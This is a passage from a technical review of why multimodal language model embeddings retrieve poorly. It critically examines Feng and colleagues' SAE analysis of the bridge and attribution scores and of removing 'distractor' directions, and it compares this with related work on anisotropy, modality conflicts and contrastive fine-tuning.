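Their results also show how averaging can hide information. Probes on the last token worked best. Probes on the average of all tokens, the kind of vector Feng and colleagues use for search, did well on some tasks and badly on others. Probes on the average of the image tokens stayed near 50%. These tokens came before the question, so they could not contain its answer, but they may still have held visual information.

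More recent results support the same conclusion. *CueClash* (2026) asked models to draw maps of the scenes in pictures. In the two models it probed, the hidden states contained far more of the correct layout than the maps did. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) used the attention of deep layers to find the relevant part of an image, then highlighted it for the model. This improved accuracy in four model families without any training, so the models had located the evidence but had not made full use of it.

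### When image and text disagree

When an image and its accompanying text conflict, the model's answer shows which one it follows. *Words or Vision* (2025) paired images with misleading text and found that many models followed the text, a tendency it calls "blind faith in text". The effect varied greatly, and Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models in Feng and colleagues' study, followed incorrect text in only 29% of cases.

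Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, also tested the reverse case. They gave four models pictures with conflicting captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked either what the picture showed or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision had more trouble reporting the caption, so they were biased towards the image. Qwen2.5-VL could usually report whichever one it was asked for, but not on CIFAR, a collection of tiny photographs.

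In every model, probes on one of the datasets recovered both the pictured object and the object in the caption. Hua and colleagues therefore asked which of the two was more prominent. They clustered the last-layer hidden states by distance and measured how closely the clusters matched the pictured objects and how closely they matched the captions. The last column gives the picture score minus the caption score for Qwen2.5-VL when the question was about the picture.

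| Dataset | Accuracy on the picture (%) | Accuracy on the caption (%) | Prominence of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7 | 86.0 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3 | 86.6 | 0.52 |
| CUB-Color | 59.4 | 78.1 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.5 | 98.3 | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4 | 98.4 | −0.28 |

Across all models, datasets and questions, the prominence of the requested modality correlated with accuracy at 0.94. An intervention suggests that the connection is partly causal. Hua and colleagues multiplied by ten the output of a single attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens. On CIFAR-10, this made the picture more prominent and raised accuracy on questions about it from 34.5% to 47.5%, while accuracy on questions about the caption fell from 98.3% to 90.5%. At least some of the visual information had therefore been present, but too weak relative to the caption to affect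 the answers.

On CIFAR, models may also prefer text without having a fixed bias, because a caption names its object unambiguously while a tiny photograph can leave doubt. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) tested this explanation by blurring images and adding noise to texts, and the models' preference shifted as either source became less reliable. The paper attributes most of the apparent over-reliance on text to the text being stronger evidence, though each model also has a bias that can add to this effect or offset it. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with prompts that state the wrong number of objects. Models corrected the prompt when there were few objects to count but stopped doing so as the number grew.

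However, models do not always follow the stronger evidence. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered well-known optical illusions so that the correct answer changed, but many models still gave the original answer. They may have recognised the illusion and recalled the usual answer without checking the picture.

### Different conclusions for answers and embeddings

For generated answers, the evidence suggests that visual information is present but unused, at least for questions about depth, position and page layout. Probes succeed on these questions where the models fail, and training the language model closes much of the gap. When a caption contradicts the picture, the relative size of the visual information also matters. Text does not dominate in general, since some models favour the image and most respond to the quality of the evidence. Results on charts suggest that finer details may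 be missing.

The best-supported claim about embeddings is that they contain visual information, but that visual differences between inputs are small compared with other differences. Rajaram and colleagues used probes to recover the object class from averaged image tokens, and the text tokens in the average probably add visual content too. Whitening improves search considerably, even though it cannot add visual information. Hua and colleagues' clustering results also fit this explanation, because distance-based clustering, like cosine similarity, depends mostly on the largest differences.

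The evidence for embeddings is less direct because Rajaram and colleagues studied a different model and tested only object classes. One could train linear probes on the pooled last-layer embeddings of Qwen3-VL to predict the objects, colours and positions in COCO photographs, and do the same for CLIP. If the probes did equally well on both models, missing visual information could not explain why Qwen3-VL is so much worse at search. If they did worse on Qwen3-VL, some of the information would have been lost or become harder to read before the search began.

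## Whether features that link image and text make embeddings alike

The embeddings of multimodal language models seem to contain visual information, but larger components outweigh it when a search compares them. Feng and colleagues think these larger components are features that link images with texts. Their argument that such features cause homogenisation has five steps:

1. A small share of the features has most of the energy.
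2. These features link matching images and texts.
3. They also contribute most to similarity scores.
4. The embeddings of different inputs therefore concentrate around the same few features and become hard to tell apart.
5. The models rely on these features because links between image and text help them generate text.

Feng and colleagues used their SAEs to measure energy, links and contributions to similarity. They inferred from these measurements that embeddings are crowded, and what causes the crowding.

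Energy is concentrated in a small share of features in all the models, but not more so in the generative ones. In the published version of the paper, Feng and colleagues find that 99% of the energy belongs to 5.43% of the features in Qwen3-VL (roughly 1,800 features) and 7.89% in PaliGemma 2 (2,600), compared with 4.50% in CLIP (320) and 2.31% in SigLIP 2 (170). If concentration alone made embeddings alike, SigLIP 2's embeddings should be the most alike, because its energy is concentrated in the smallest share of features.

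### The bridge score and the retrieval attribution score

Papadimitriou and colleagues designed the bridge score for pairs of features, to find out which image features work together with which text features. Let $u_i$ be the activation of feature $i$ on a photograph and $v_j$ the activation of feature $j$ on its caption. The bridge score of the pair is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[u_i\,v_j]\; d_i^{\top} d_j$$

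The average over matching photographs and captions is high if the two features often fire strongly together. The second factor is high if their directions are similar. The scores of all pairs form the bridge matrix $B$, which has about a billion entries for a dictionary of 32,768 features.

Feng and colleagues add the retrieval attribution score, which measures how much a single feature contributes to the similarity of matching pairs:

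$$A_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[u_i \sum_{j} (d_i^{\top} d_j)\, v_j \;+\; v_i \sum_{j} (d_i^{\top} d_j)\, u_j\Big]$$

The first sum compares feature $i$ in the photograph with everything in the caption, and the second compares feature $i$ in the caption with everything in the photograph.

Feng and colleagues describe these as distinct metrics, but multiplying out the second formula gives

$$A_i = \sum_{j} B_{ij} + \sum_{j} B_{ji}$$

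A feature's attribution score is therefore the sum of its row in the bridge matrix plus the sum of its column. Adding up the attribution scores of all features counts every entry of $B$ twice:

$$\sum_i A_i = 2\sum_{i,j} B_{ij} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h_{\text{image}}^{\top}\,\hat h_{\text{text}}\big]$$

The right-hand side is twice the average inner product of matching reconstructions, which equals their cosine similarity if all reconstructions have length 1.

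Suppose a dictionary has three features. Feature 1 fires at 2 on both the photograph and the caption. Feature 2 fires at 1 on the photograph only, and feature 3 fires at 1 on the caption only. The directions of features 2 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and both are perpendicular to that of feature 1. The only nonzero entries of $B$ are $B_{11} = 4$ and $B_{23} = 0.5$. The attribution scores are 8, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 9, twice the inner product of 4.5.

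### How much the top features overlap

For each model, Feng and colleagues ranked the features by energy, bridge score and attribution score, and took the top 1% of each ranking. They compared these sets by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in all the compared sets divided by the number in at least one. Identical sets score 1, and two random sets of this size would score about 0.005.

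| Model | Energy and bridge | Energy and attribution | Bridge and attribution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Chameleon-7B | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The overlaps are large, since a score of 0.85 means that 92% of the features in one set are also in the other. They are higher in every multimodal language model than in either contrastive model. Feng and colleagues conclude that much of the energy in the generative models is in features that link image and text, while the smaller overlap in CLIP and SigLIP 2 makes their embeddings easier to tell apart.

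A chance level of 0.005 is too low a baseline, because most features hardly ever fire and could not reach any of the top sets. Two random sets of 328 drawn from the roughly 1,800 features that hold 99% of Qwen3-VL's energy would have an overlap of about 0.10. The same calculation for SigLIP 2 gives nearly 0.3. The reported overlaps are still higher than these baselines, and the baselines do not explain the difference between the two families.

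But the families are less distinct than the averages suggest, since CLIP is closer to Qwen3-VL than to SigLIP 2 in three of the four columns. Among the multimodal language models, more overlap is not associated with worse retrieval. PaliGemma 2 has the highest overlap of all three sets and the best M-BEIR average.

The procedure could account for some of the difference. The top 1% is 328 features for a multimodal language model and 72 for a contrastive one, so the cut-off falls at a different point in the ranking. With sets of 72, one more shared feature changes the score by almost 0.02. CLIP's reported scores fall between the values that two such sets can produce, so they may be averages over several runs. Mean pooling probably matters more, because it favours features that are weakly active at every token, and these tend to rank high on all three measures.

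### Overlap that follows from the definitions

Energy is part of both other scores. If $I_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on images and $T_j$ that of feature $j$ on texts, the first factor of the bridge score is

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i\,v_j] = I_i\,T_j + \operatorname{Cov}(u_i, v_j)$$

Only the covariance depends on which caption belongs to which photograph, since the product $I_i T_j$ would be the same if every photograph came with a random caption.

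A feature that fires at 1 on every input has a bridge score with itself of 1, all of it from the product of averages. A surfboard feature that fires at 2 on 5% of the photographs and on their captions scores 0.2, of which 0.19 is covariance. The constant feature scores five times as high, although only the surfboard feature helps to match a photograph with its caption.

A high bridge score therefore doesn't show that a feature links a picture to its own description. Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio of bridge scores has a similar limitation, since it doesn't measure whether matching pairs are more similar than other pairs.

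One could correct for this by computing $B$ again with shuffled captions and subtracting the result, which leaves only the covariance part. The shuffled matrix would also be a better baseline for the overlaps. If its top features coincided with the high-energy features just as often, the overlap would not be evidence of links between matching inputs.

Features that fire on everything would make embeddings more alike, so the claim about crowding could still be true. But this criticism undermines the explanation for it, because a constant feature adds as much to the similarity between a photograph and an unrelated caption as it does between a photograph and its own caption.

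The overlaps are also hard to interpret because the paper gives no rule for turning the bridge matrix into one score per feature. Feng and colleagues cannot have added each feature's row and column, because that would reproduce the attribution score and make the two top sets identical, which they are not. The rule affects which features can reach the top set. A row sum is zero for any feature that never fires on images, a column sum is zero for any feature that never fires on text, and a diagonal entry is zero unless the feature fires on both.

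### Text features or linking features

According to Feng and colleagues, most of the 32,768 features respond only to text, but the dominant ones (the top 328) link text and images. They also conclude that embeddings concentrate around "similar text-driven features". This would require the top features to lean towards text, but the paper doesn't report their modality scores.

If these scores are near 0.5, the top features are about equally active on photographs and captions. Most features in the dictionary would then come from text, but most of the activity would not, so "text-driven" would be the wrong description. The top features could still make embeddings alike if they fired on nearly every input.

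If the scores are near 1, the top features are almost inactive on photographs, so they could make captions resemble one another but could not do the same for photographs. That would fit the models' M-BEIR scores, which are poor for text-only search but close to CLIP's for image-only search. These features could still have high bridge scores if some image features have similar directions, as in the pairs that Papadimitriou and colleagues found in contrastive models.

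The bridge rule could help decide between the two cases. In Qwen3-VL, about 92% of the features with the highest energy also have the highest bridge scores. If Feng and colleagues used row sums or diagonal entries, nearly all of these features must fire on images. A more direct test would be to compute the modality scores of the top 328 features from the released SAE weights.

### Measuring how alike embeddings are

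Homogenisation is a property of embeddings, and one can measure it without an SAE. The usual measure is the mean cosine similarity of $N$ randomly chosen inputs:

$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(h_i, h_j)$$

A value near 1 means that all embeddings lie in a narrow cone, a condition researchers call anisotropy. Effective rank measures how many directions the embeddings use. If $p_k$ is the share of the total variance along the $k$-th principal direction, one common version is

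$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Mean cosine similarity can rise while effective rank stays the same. The embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have a mean cosine similarity of −0.33. Adding (10, 0) to each raises the mean to 0.99, and the first and third embeddings, which pointed in opposite directions, now have a similarity of 1. The addition doesn't change the variance, so the effective rank is still 2. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) also separates these two properties, using mean cosine similarity to measure how separable individual vectors are and IsoScore to measure how evenly their variance fills the available dimensions.

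Feng and colleagues report neither measure for their models, but measurements exist for related ones. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared unrelated questions in several language models, including some Qwen models. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) compared 400 sentences in four Turkish BERT-type models, which learn to fill in hidden words and do not generate text. *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites an earlier result for BERT itself. *UISearch* (2025), a paper on searching pictures of software interfaces, compared different screenshots.

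| Model | Training task | Mean cosine similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several Qwen-family models | Predict the next word | Above 0.90 | *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* |
| BERT | Fill in hidden words | About 0.99 | *Lost in State Space* |
| Four Turkish models | Fill in hidden words | 0.78 to 0.98 | *MoganBert-TR* |
| CLIP, two versions | Match images and texts | 0.94 and 0.96 | *UISearch* |
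| SigLIP, several versions | Match images and texts | 0.87 to 0.91 | *UISearch* |

The rows are not directly comparable, because screenshots resemble each other more than random photographs do. Still, embeddings can end up close together after any of these kinds of training. In the Turkish models, effective rank hardly varied (118 to 127), even though mean similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. The differences in similarity therefore seem to come mostly from an offset common to all sentences, as in the example with (10, 0).

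Search can be accurate even when the mean similarity is high, because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores. *UISearch* treats the difference between scores of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 as noise, but differences this small can separate matching pairs from others if the scores within each group vary little. If matching pairs average 0.97 and others 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.005, the gap is four standard deviations. With averages of 0.30 and 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the gap is only two, although the embeddings are much more spread out. For Qwen3-VL and CLIP, the gap in standard deviations would be more informative than the mean similarity alone.

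*Multimodal Representation Alignment for Cross-modal Information Retrieval* (2025) provides the closest independent support for the link between alignment and crowding. It found extremely high similarities and poor retrieval in Meta-Transformer, a model that processes many kinds of input, and suggested that excessive alignment may make embeddings less diverse. However, because it compares different models, it can't separate the effect of alignment from the effects of their other differences.

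The same paper explains that contrastive models can also be crowded because their loss requires matching pairs to be more similar than other pairs, but does not require unrelated inputs to be perpendicular. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) adds that some dimensions in CLIP and SigLIP mainly hold irrelevant information. A model can apparently retrieve well without using its whole embedding space.

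### Whether training for generation is the cause

Crowding occurs in the BERT-type models, so it does not require training for generation. The claim that image-text links serve generation also fits poorly with the layer Feng and colleagues studied. In three of their four models, no later computation uses the last-layer hidden states of image tokens, so links found there cannot help the model generate text. Those links could still be a side effect of earlier layers that do help.

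*ShiftRAG* (2026) found that the hidden states of different tokens became more alike through the layers of the generative language models Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and that effective rank fell. Both changes were especially clear in the late layers. The drop was even stronger in GritLM, a version of Mistral trained for both generation and retrieval, so training for retrieval does not always reverse the effect. But these measurements compare tokens, and two passages can have very different averages even if the tokens within each are alike.

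A better test is to measure one model before and after contrastive fine-tuning. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning*, did this with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which processes text, images, audio and video. They removed its language model, fine-tuned it on pairs of sentences and put it back. Before the training, the embeddings of all four kinds of input were crowded together. Afterwards, all four were more spread out, even though the training used only text.

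They also measured whether images and texts had the same neighbours. For each photograph, they found the $k$ most similar photographs, and for its caption the $k$ most similar captions. If $S_{\text{image}}$ and $S_{\text{text}}$ are the two sets of neighbours, the alignment of the pair is

$$m = \frac{|S_{\text{image}} \cap S_{\text{text}}|}{k}$$

With $k = 10$ and three shared neighbours, $m$ is 0.3. In Qwen2.5-VL, this alignment rose after the same text-only training. If stronger links between image and text made embeddings alike, training that spreads embeddings out should weaken those links. The results suggest the opposite, but Xiao and colleagues measured spread and alignment in different models, and shared neighbours are not the same as high bridge scores.

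Their search results are consistent with this. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-VL without fine-tuning, after contrastive training on sentence pairs, and after contrastive training on 800,000 images with captions. The version trained on sentence pairs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model | Contrastive training | Multilingual image retrieval | Document understanding | Average of six tasks |
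|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 31.73 | 28.82 | 51.49 |
| 3B | Sentence pairs | 51.61 | 57.90 | 66.28 |
| 3B | Images and captions | 25.15 | 48.91 | 53.38 |
| 7B | None | 40.31 | 28.82 | 52.92 |
| 7B | Sentence pairs | 56.64 | 67.49 | 71.98 |
| 7B | Images and captions | 18.24 | 44.89 | 50.02 |

The two untuned models score within 0.01 of each other on five of the six tasks, which is probably a copying error. The image retrieval scores differ and seem unaffected by the error. Training on sentences raised them by 20 and 16 points, while training on images and captions lowered them by 7 and 22. A contrastive loss is therefore not enough by itself, and the data and the way the weights change also matter.

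Other before-and-after comparisons gave mixed results. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study in economic history, fine-tuned a BERT-type model on historical texts with a contrastive loss, and the mean similarity of nearest neighbours fell from 0.974 to 0.655. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) studied the vectors of single words in language models that can also read the words to the right. Contrastive training made these vectors less alike when it used no labelled pairs, but more alike when it did.

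All these experiments show what contrastive training does to a finished model, so they don't establish that generative training caused the crowding. Xiao and colleagues have some evidence that generative training helps with search. Across several models, those that were better at generation before contrastive training produced better embeddings after it. Larger or better-trained models may do better at both, so the researchers also gave one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, extra training in transcribing Southeast Asian documents and describing pictures before the usual contrastive training. This could improve its search for such documents, although extra training in transcription alone at low resolution made that search worse.

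They support their view with an upper bound on the contrastive loss after fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} \le \log N - I(X;Y) + \epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$N$ is the number of candidates in the loss, and $I(X;Y)$ is the information about the output $Y$ that the generative model extracts from the input $X$. The last term grows as fine-tuning moves the model further from its original state $P$ to a new state $Q$, and shrinks as the number of training examples $n$ increases. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. But $\epsilon$ stands for whatever fine-tuning fails to achieve, so any shortfall can be attributed to a larger $\epsilon$. The theorem does not prove that better generators have a smaller $\epsilon$, which is an assumption.

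Two other papers are evidence against a simple conflict between generation and retrieval. *CREM* (2026) trained a multimodal model on both tasks, and it retrieved better than models trained on retrieval data alone. *VidVec* (2026) took embeddings from an intermediate layer of video models trained mainly for generation. Without further training, a two-stage search using these embeddings outperformed several models trained for retrieval. If generation makes embeddings alike, the effect may be limited to the final layers.

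A direct test of the cause would need three checkpoints of the same model: the original language model, the multimodal version after generative training, and that version after contrastive fine-tuning. At each stage, researchers could measure mean similarity, effective rank and the gap between matching and non-matching pairs, and compute the bridge matrix with matching and shuffled captions. The first checkpoint can only process text, so comparisons with it would have to use captions alone. If Feng and colleagues' explanation is right, caption embeddings should become more alike during multimodal generative training, and the covariance part of the bridge matrix should shrink when contrastive training spreads the embeddings out. If caption embeddings were already just as alike in the original language model, learning to link images with text could not be the cause.

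## Removing the features that weigh most in similarity scores

Feng and colleagues call the features with the highest attribution scores distractors, because they think these features raise the similarity of right and wrong candidates alike. To test this, they removed the features' directions from the embeddings and repeated the search. The results became much better in all four multimodal language models, whereas they should have become worse if these features helped to find the right captions.

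This is stronger evidence than the overlaps between feature rankings, because it comes from changing the embeddings and observing the effect. Something in the removed directions harmed search, but it is less clear what that was or whether finding it requires an SAE.

### The removal procedure

The attribution score is a feature's average contribution to the similarity of matching photographs and captions. Feng and colleagues took the top 1% of features by this score, about 328 of 32,768, and stacked their directions as the rows of a matrix $D_R$. They then computed its singular value decomposition:

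$$D_R = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The decomposition orders them by how closely the 328 feature directions, taken together, follow them. Feng and colleagues kept the first $r$ columns, $V_r$, and subtracted each embedding's projection onto them:

$$\tilde h = h - V_r V_r^{\top} h$$

Finally, they scaled $\tilde h$ to length 1 and searched again with the new embeddings.

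This procedure uses the SAE only to choose which directions to remove. It subtracts them from the original embedding, not from the SAE's reconstruction, and this removes everything along those directions, whichever feature it came from. A useful feature outside the top 1% is therefore weakened if its direction overlaps with the removed ones.

Feng and colleagues do not state $r$ in either version of the paper or in the notes on their released SAEs, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to get it from their code. The procedure removes 8% of the dimensions of Qwen3-VL's embeddings, 9% of Qwen2-VL's and 14% of PaliGemma 2's if $r$ is 328, but little more than a few dominant directions if $r$ is 5.

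The value of $r$ also determines which features are removed. SAE training usually keeps all dictionary directions at the same length, in which case the decomposition prioritises directions that many of the 328 features share, regardless of their attribution scores. With a small $r$, even the feature with the highest score could remain if few others point in a similar direction.

### Results on COCO

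The task was to find a caption for a COCO photograph. The table gives Recall@1 in per cent. The first version of the paper used 3,000 queries, and the published version reports results for the whole dataset.

| Model | First version, before | First version, after | Published, before | Published, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.95 | 7.18 | 5.60 | 13.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.60 | 4.23 | 4.71 | 17.04 |
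| PaliGemma 2 3B | 6.07 | 24.47 | 5.94 | 23.18 |
| Chameleon-7B | 1.79 | 3.32 | 1.79 | 9.02 |

Recall rose in every case, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Removing the features multiplied Qwen3-VL's recall by 1.6 in the first version and by 3.6 in the published one. Sampling does not explain the difference, because with 3,000 queries a recall of 4.71% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a random sample would very rarely give 2.60%. Some other part of the set-up must have changed, and Feng and colleagues do not say what.

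Chameleon's Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 before removal are the same in both versions, so they probably come from the smaller test. Its Recall@5 is 7.58% there and 9.18% in the M-BEIR results for the same task. This difference is too small to matter, since removal raised Recall@5 to 24.12%.

Removing the features closes only part of the gap to the contrastive models. Recall@5 after removal was between 24% and 47% in the four models, compared with 79% for CLIP. Feng and colleagues report the experiment only for COCO, which they also used to train the SAEs. They do not report it for CLIP or SigLIP 2, although they had an SAE for each. If removing the top features also improved CLIP's search, distractors would not be a weakness specific to generative models.

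### Shared offsets and irrelevant variation

According to Feng and colleagues, distractors "inflate similarity scores regardless of semantic relevance". But a feature that adds the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the ranking, so a distractor does harm only if it adds more to some wrong candidates' scores than to the right one's.

Suppose embeddings have four entries. The first, the offset, is 10 for every input. The second, the nuisance entry, is 3 or −3 for reasons unrelated to the subject. The third is 1 if the input contains a bicycle and 0 otherwise, and the fourth does the same for a horse. A photograph of a bicycle has the embedding (10, 3, 1, 0). The correct caption has (10, −3, 1, 0), and a wrong caption, about a horse, has (10, 3, 0, 1).

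| Entries removed | Similarity to the right caption | Similarity to the wrong caption | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 0.991 | Wrong |
| Offset | −0.8 | 0.9 | Wrong |
| Nuisance | 1.000 | 0.990 | Right |
| Offset and nuisance | 1 | 0 | Right |

The offset makes the similarities high, and the nuisance entry causes the wrong caption to rank first. Removing only the offset spreads the embeddings out but doesn't change which caption ranks first. Removing only the nuisance entry corrects the order, but the two similarities are then almost equal.

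The modality gap is an offset that causes mistakes in mixed pools because only some candidates have it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, showed this by replacing text documents with screenshots of the same text. They measured CLIP's results with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten. CLIP scored 0.22 when all documents were text and 0.36 when all were screenshots. When 99% were screenshots, it scored 0.02, because the few remaining texts ranked first regardless of relevance. Subtracting the average image embedding from all images and the average text embedding from all texts largely removed the problem. Across their tests, this raised NDCG@10 by up to 26 percentage points.

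Different offsets for images and texts can matter even when all the candidates are captions. Let a photograph's embedding be $o_I + q$ and a caption's $o_T + x$, where $o_I$ and $o_T$ are the averages for each modality. Their inner product is

$$(o_I+q)^{\top}(o_T+x) = o_I^{\top}o_T + q^{\top}o_T + o_I^{\top}x + q^{\top}x$$

Only $q^{\top}x$ compares what is particular to the photograph with what is particular to the caption. For a given photograph, $o_I^{\top}o_T$ and $q^{\top}o_T$ are the same for every caption, so they do not affect the ranking. $o_I^{\top}x$ differs between captions but does not depend on the photograph, so it favours the same captions in every search. This term fits the description of a distractor well, and subtracting the averages would be enough to remove it.

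### What an average over matching pairs leaves out

A feature helps a search if it adds more to the score of the right candidate than to the scores of wrong ones. The attribution score cannot show this, because it contains no wrong candidates. Let $c_i(q,x)$ be the contribution of feature $i$ to the similarity of query $q$ and candidate $x$. For a right candidate $x^{+}$ and a wrong one $x^{-}$, the ranking depends on the difference:

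$$\Delta_i = c_i(q,x^{+}) - c_i(q,x^{-})$$

A useful feature has a positive average $\Delta_i$. A feature with an average near zero and a large standard deviation adds noise to the ranking.

The next table applies this to the example and lists contributions to the inner product. We assume that the nuisance entry is 3 or −3 with equal probability, independently for each input, and that half of all photographs contain a bicycle.

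| Entry | Average over matching pairs | Average of $\Delta_i$ | Standard deviation of $\Delta_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuisance | 0 | 0 | 12.7 |
| Bicycle | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Ranking the entries by their contribution to the similarity scores of matching pairs puts the offset first, the bicycle next and the nuisance entry last. Removing entries from the top of this list would delete the offset, which doesn't affect the order of the scores, and then the bicycle, which is useful, while leaving the harmful nuisance entry in place.

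But removing the top features did improve search in the real models, so at least one of them must be harmful. The most likely candidates have both a high average and large variation. An entry that is 13 on half of the inputs and 7 on the rest would contribute about 100 to the score of the average matching pair, like the offset. It would also disturb the ranking far more than the nuisance entry, because the standard deviation of $\Delta_i$ would be 44.3 instead of 12.7. Such features get high attribution scores because of their high average, and removing them improves search because of their large variation.

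Feng and colleagues removed all the selected directions together, so their result measures only the combined effect. Some of the 328 features may be useful, and the gain may come from just a few of the others. Computing the average and standard deviation of $\Delta_i$ for each feature, with wrong captions drawn at random, would show which ones are distractors.

### Missing controls

Feng and colleagues only compare search before and after removing the directions. They do not report the effect of removing the same number of directions chosen in another way.

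The simplest control is to remove random directions. A random subspace with 328 dimensions contains on average 8% of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional vector, so removing it would leave any dominant direction almost intact and would probably change the results very little. *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, a 2026 study of compressing text embeddings, cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that removing up to half of the dimensions at random harms retrieval only slightly. The gains are therefore unlikely to come merely from making the embeddings smaller.

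A harder test would be to remove the features with the highest energy. Feng and colleagues report that in the multimodal language models, 79% to 87% of the top features by attribution are also among the top features by energy, so removing the most active features would delete mostly the same directions. If this worked just as well, the result would not depend specifically on how much a feature contributes to matching pairs.

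The most informative control would be to remove the same number of principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Computing them does not require an SAE. If removing them gave the same improvement, the experiment would show that a few high-variance directions make the search worse, but it would not support any claim about the features an SAE finds.

### Dominant directions in text embeddings

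Researchers had found such directions years earlier in text-only embedding models. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied lists of word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which assign one fixed vector to each word. The vectors in each list shared a large common part, between a sixth and a half of their average length. After Mu and Viswanath subtracted it, about ten of the 300 dimensions still had much more variance than the rest.

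"All-but-the-Top" subtracted the average vector from word embeddings and removed the top principal components, with one component per hundred dimensions as a rule of thumb. Similarity scores for word pairs then agreed better with human judgements in nearly every test. For GloVe on a set of rare words, the correlation rose from 46.41 to 52.04 on a scale of 100. For sentences, represented by the average of their word vectors, the improvement averaged 4% across 21 datasets. The same rule would remove about 41 directions from Qwen3-VL's embeddings.

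In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found a more extreme pattern in the hidden states of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They split the cosine similarity of random token pairs into contributions from each of the 768 entries. In two late layers of XLNet, a single entry supplied at least 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, this entry averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero.

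They also tested whether the dominant entries act as an offset or vary between tokens, by computing all similarities with and without the largest contributors and measuring how well one set predicted the other. In the last layer of GPT-2, the similarities without the largest contributor still explained 82% of the variance of the original ones, so this entry was mostly an offset. Without the three largest, they explained only 23%. In the last layer of XLNet, removing one entry lowered the explained variance to 3%, so the order of the similarities had depended almost entirely on that entry.

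Subtracting each entry's average brought the similarities closer to human judgements in most models, but it helped little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant entries vary widely. Of the corrections tested, subtracting the average and then dividing each entry by its standard deviation worked best overall.

These results suggest an alternative explanation for the removal experiment. The 328 features may all point partly along a few dominant directions that large language models have anyway, and the singular value decomposition would find exactly those directions. This could happen without text dominance or links between images and text.

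Timkey and van Schijndel also give a reason to doubt that distractors help with text generation. When they set single entries to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet, removing those that dominate cosine similarity hardly changed the model's predictions. If the same is true of Qwen3-VL, its distractors are a by-product and not something it needs to write well. One could check this by removing the same subspace from the last-layer hidden states while the model describes a picture.

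### More recent tests with controls

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, ran several of the controls missing from the removal experiment. They used text models already trained to produce embeddings of length 1. For such embeddings, the mean cosine similarity of two random inputs is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, where $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is the length of the average embedding, so a greater length means the embeddings are more alike. At a length of 0.85, the mean similarity is 0.72.

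They compared corrections on five models, with several hundred tasks for each. The table gives the change in the average score, in percentage points.

| Model | $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | Remove a random direction | Remove the average direction | Remove the top component | Remove the top three components | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.00 | +0.62 | +0.56 | +0.58 | −5.18 |
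| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | −0.02 | +0.69 | +0.87 | +0.78 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | −0.01 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.14 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.04 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Removing a random direction had almost no effect, while removing a dominant one helped slightly in the models with the largest offsets. Removing either of two dominant directions, the average direction or the top principal component, changed the score by about the same amount, even though the two were nearly perpendicular in three of the five models. An improvement after removing a direction is therefore weak evidence that it is the only or main cause.

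These gains are far smaller than those for Qwen3-VL and PaliGemma 2, probably because contrastive training had already corrected most of the problem in the text models. That may also be why whitening, the strongest correction, made all five text models worse. In a model trained for search, the directions with the most variance are likely to be useful.

### What the dominant directions may represent

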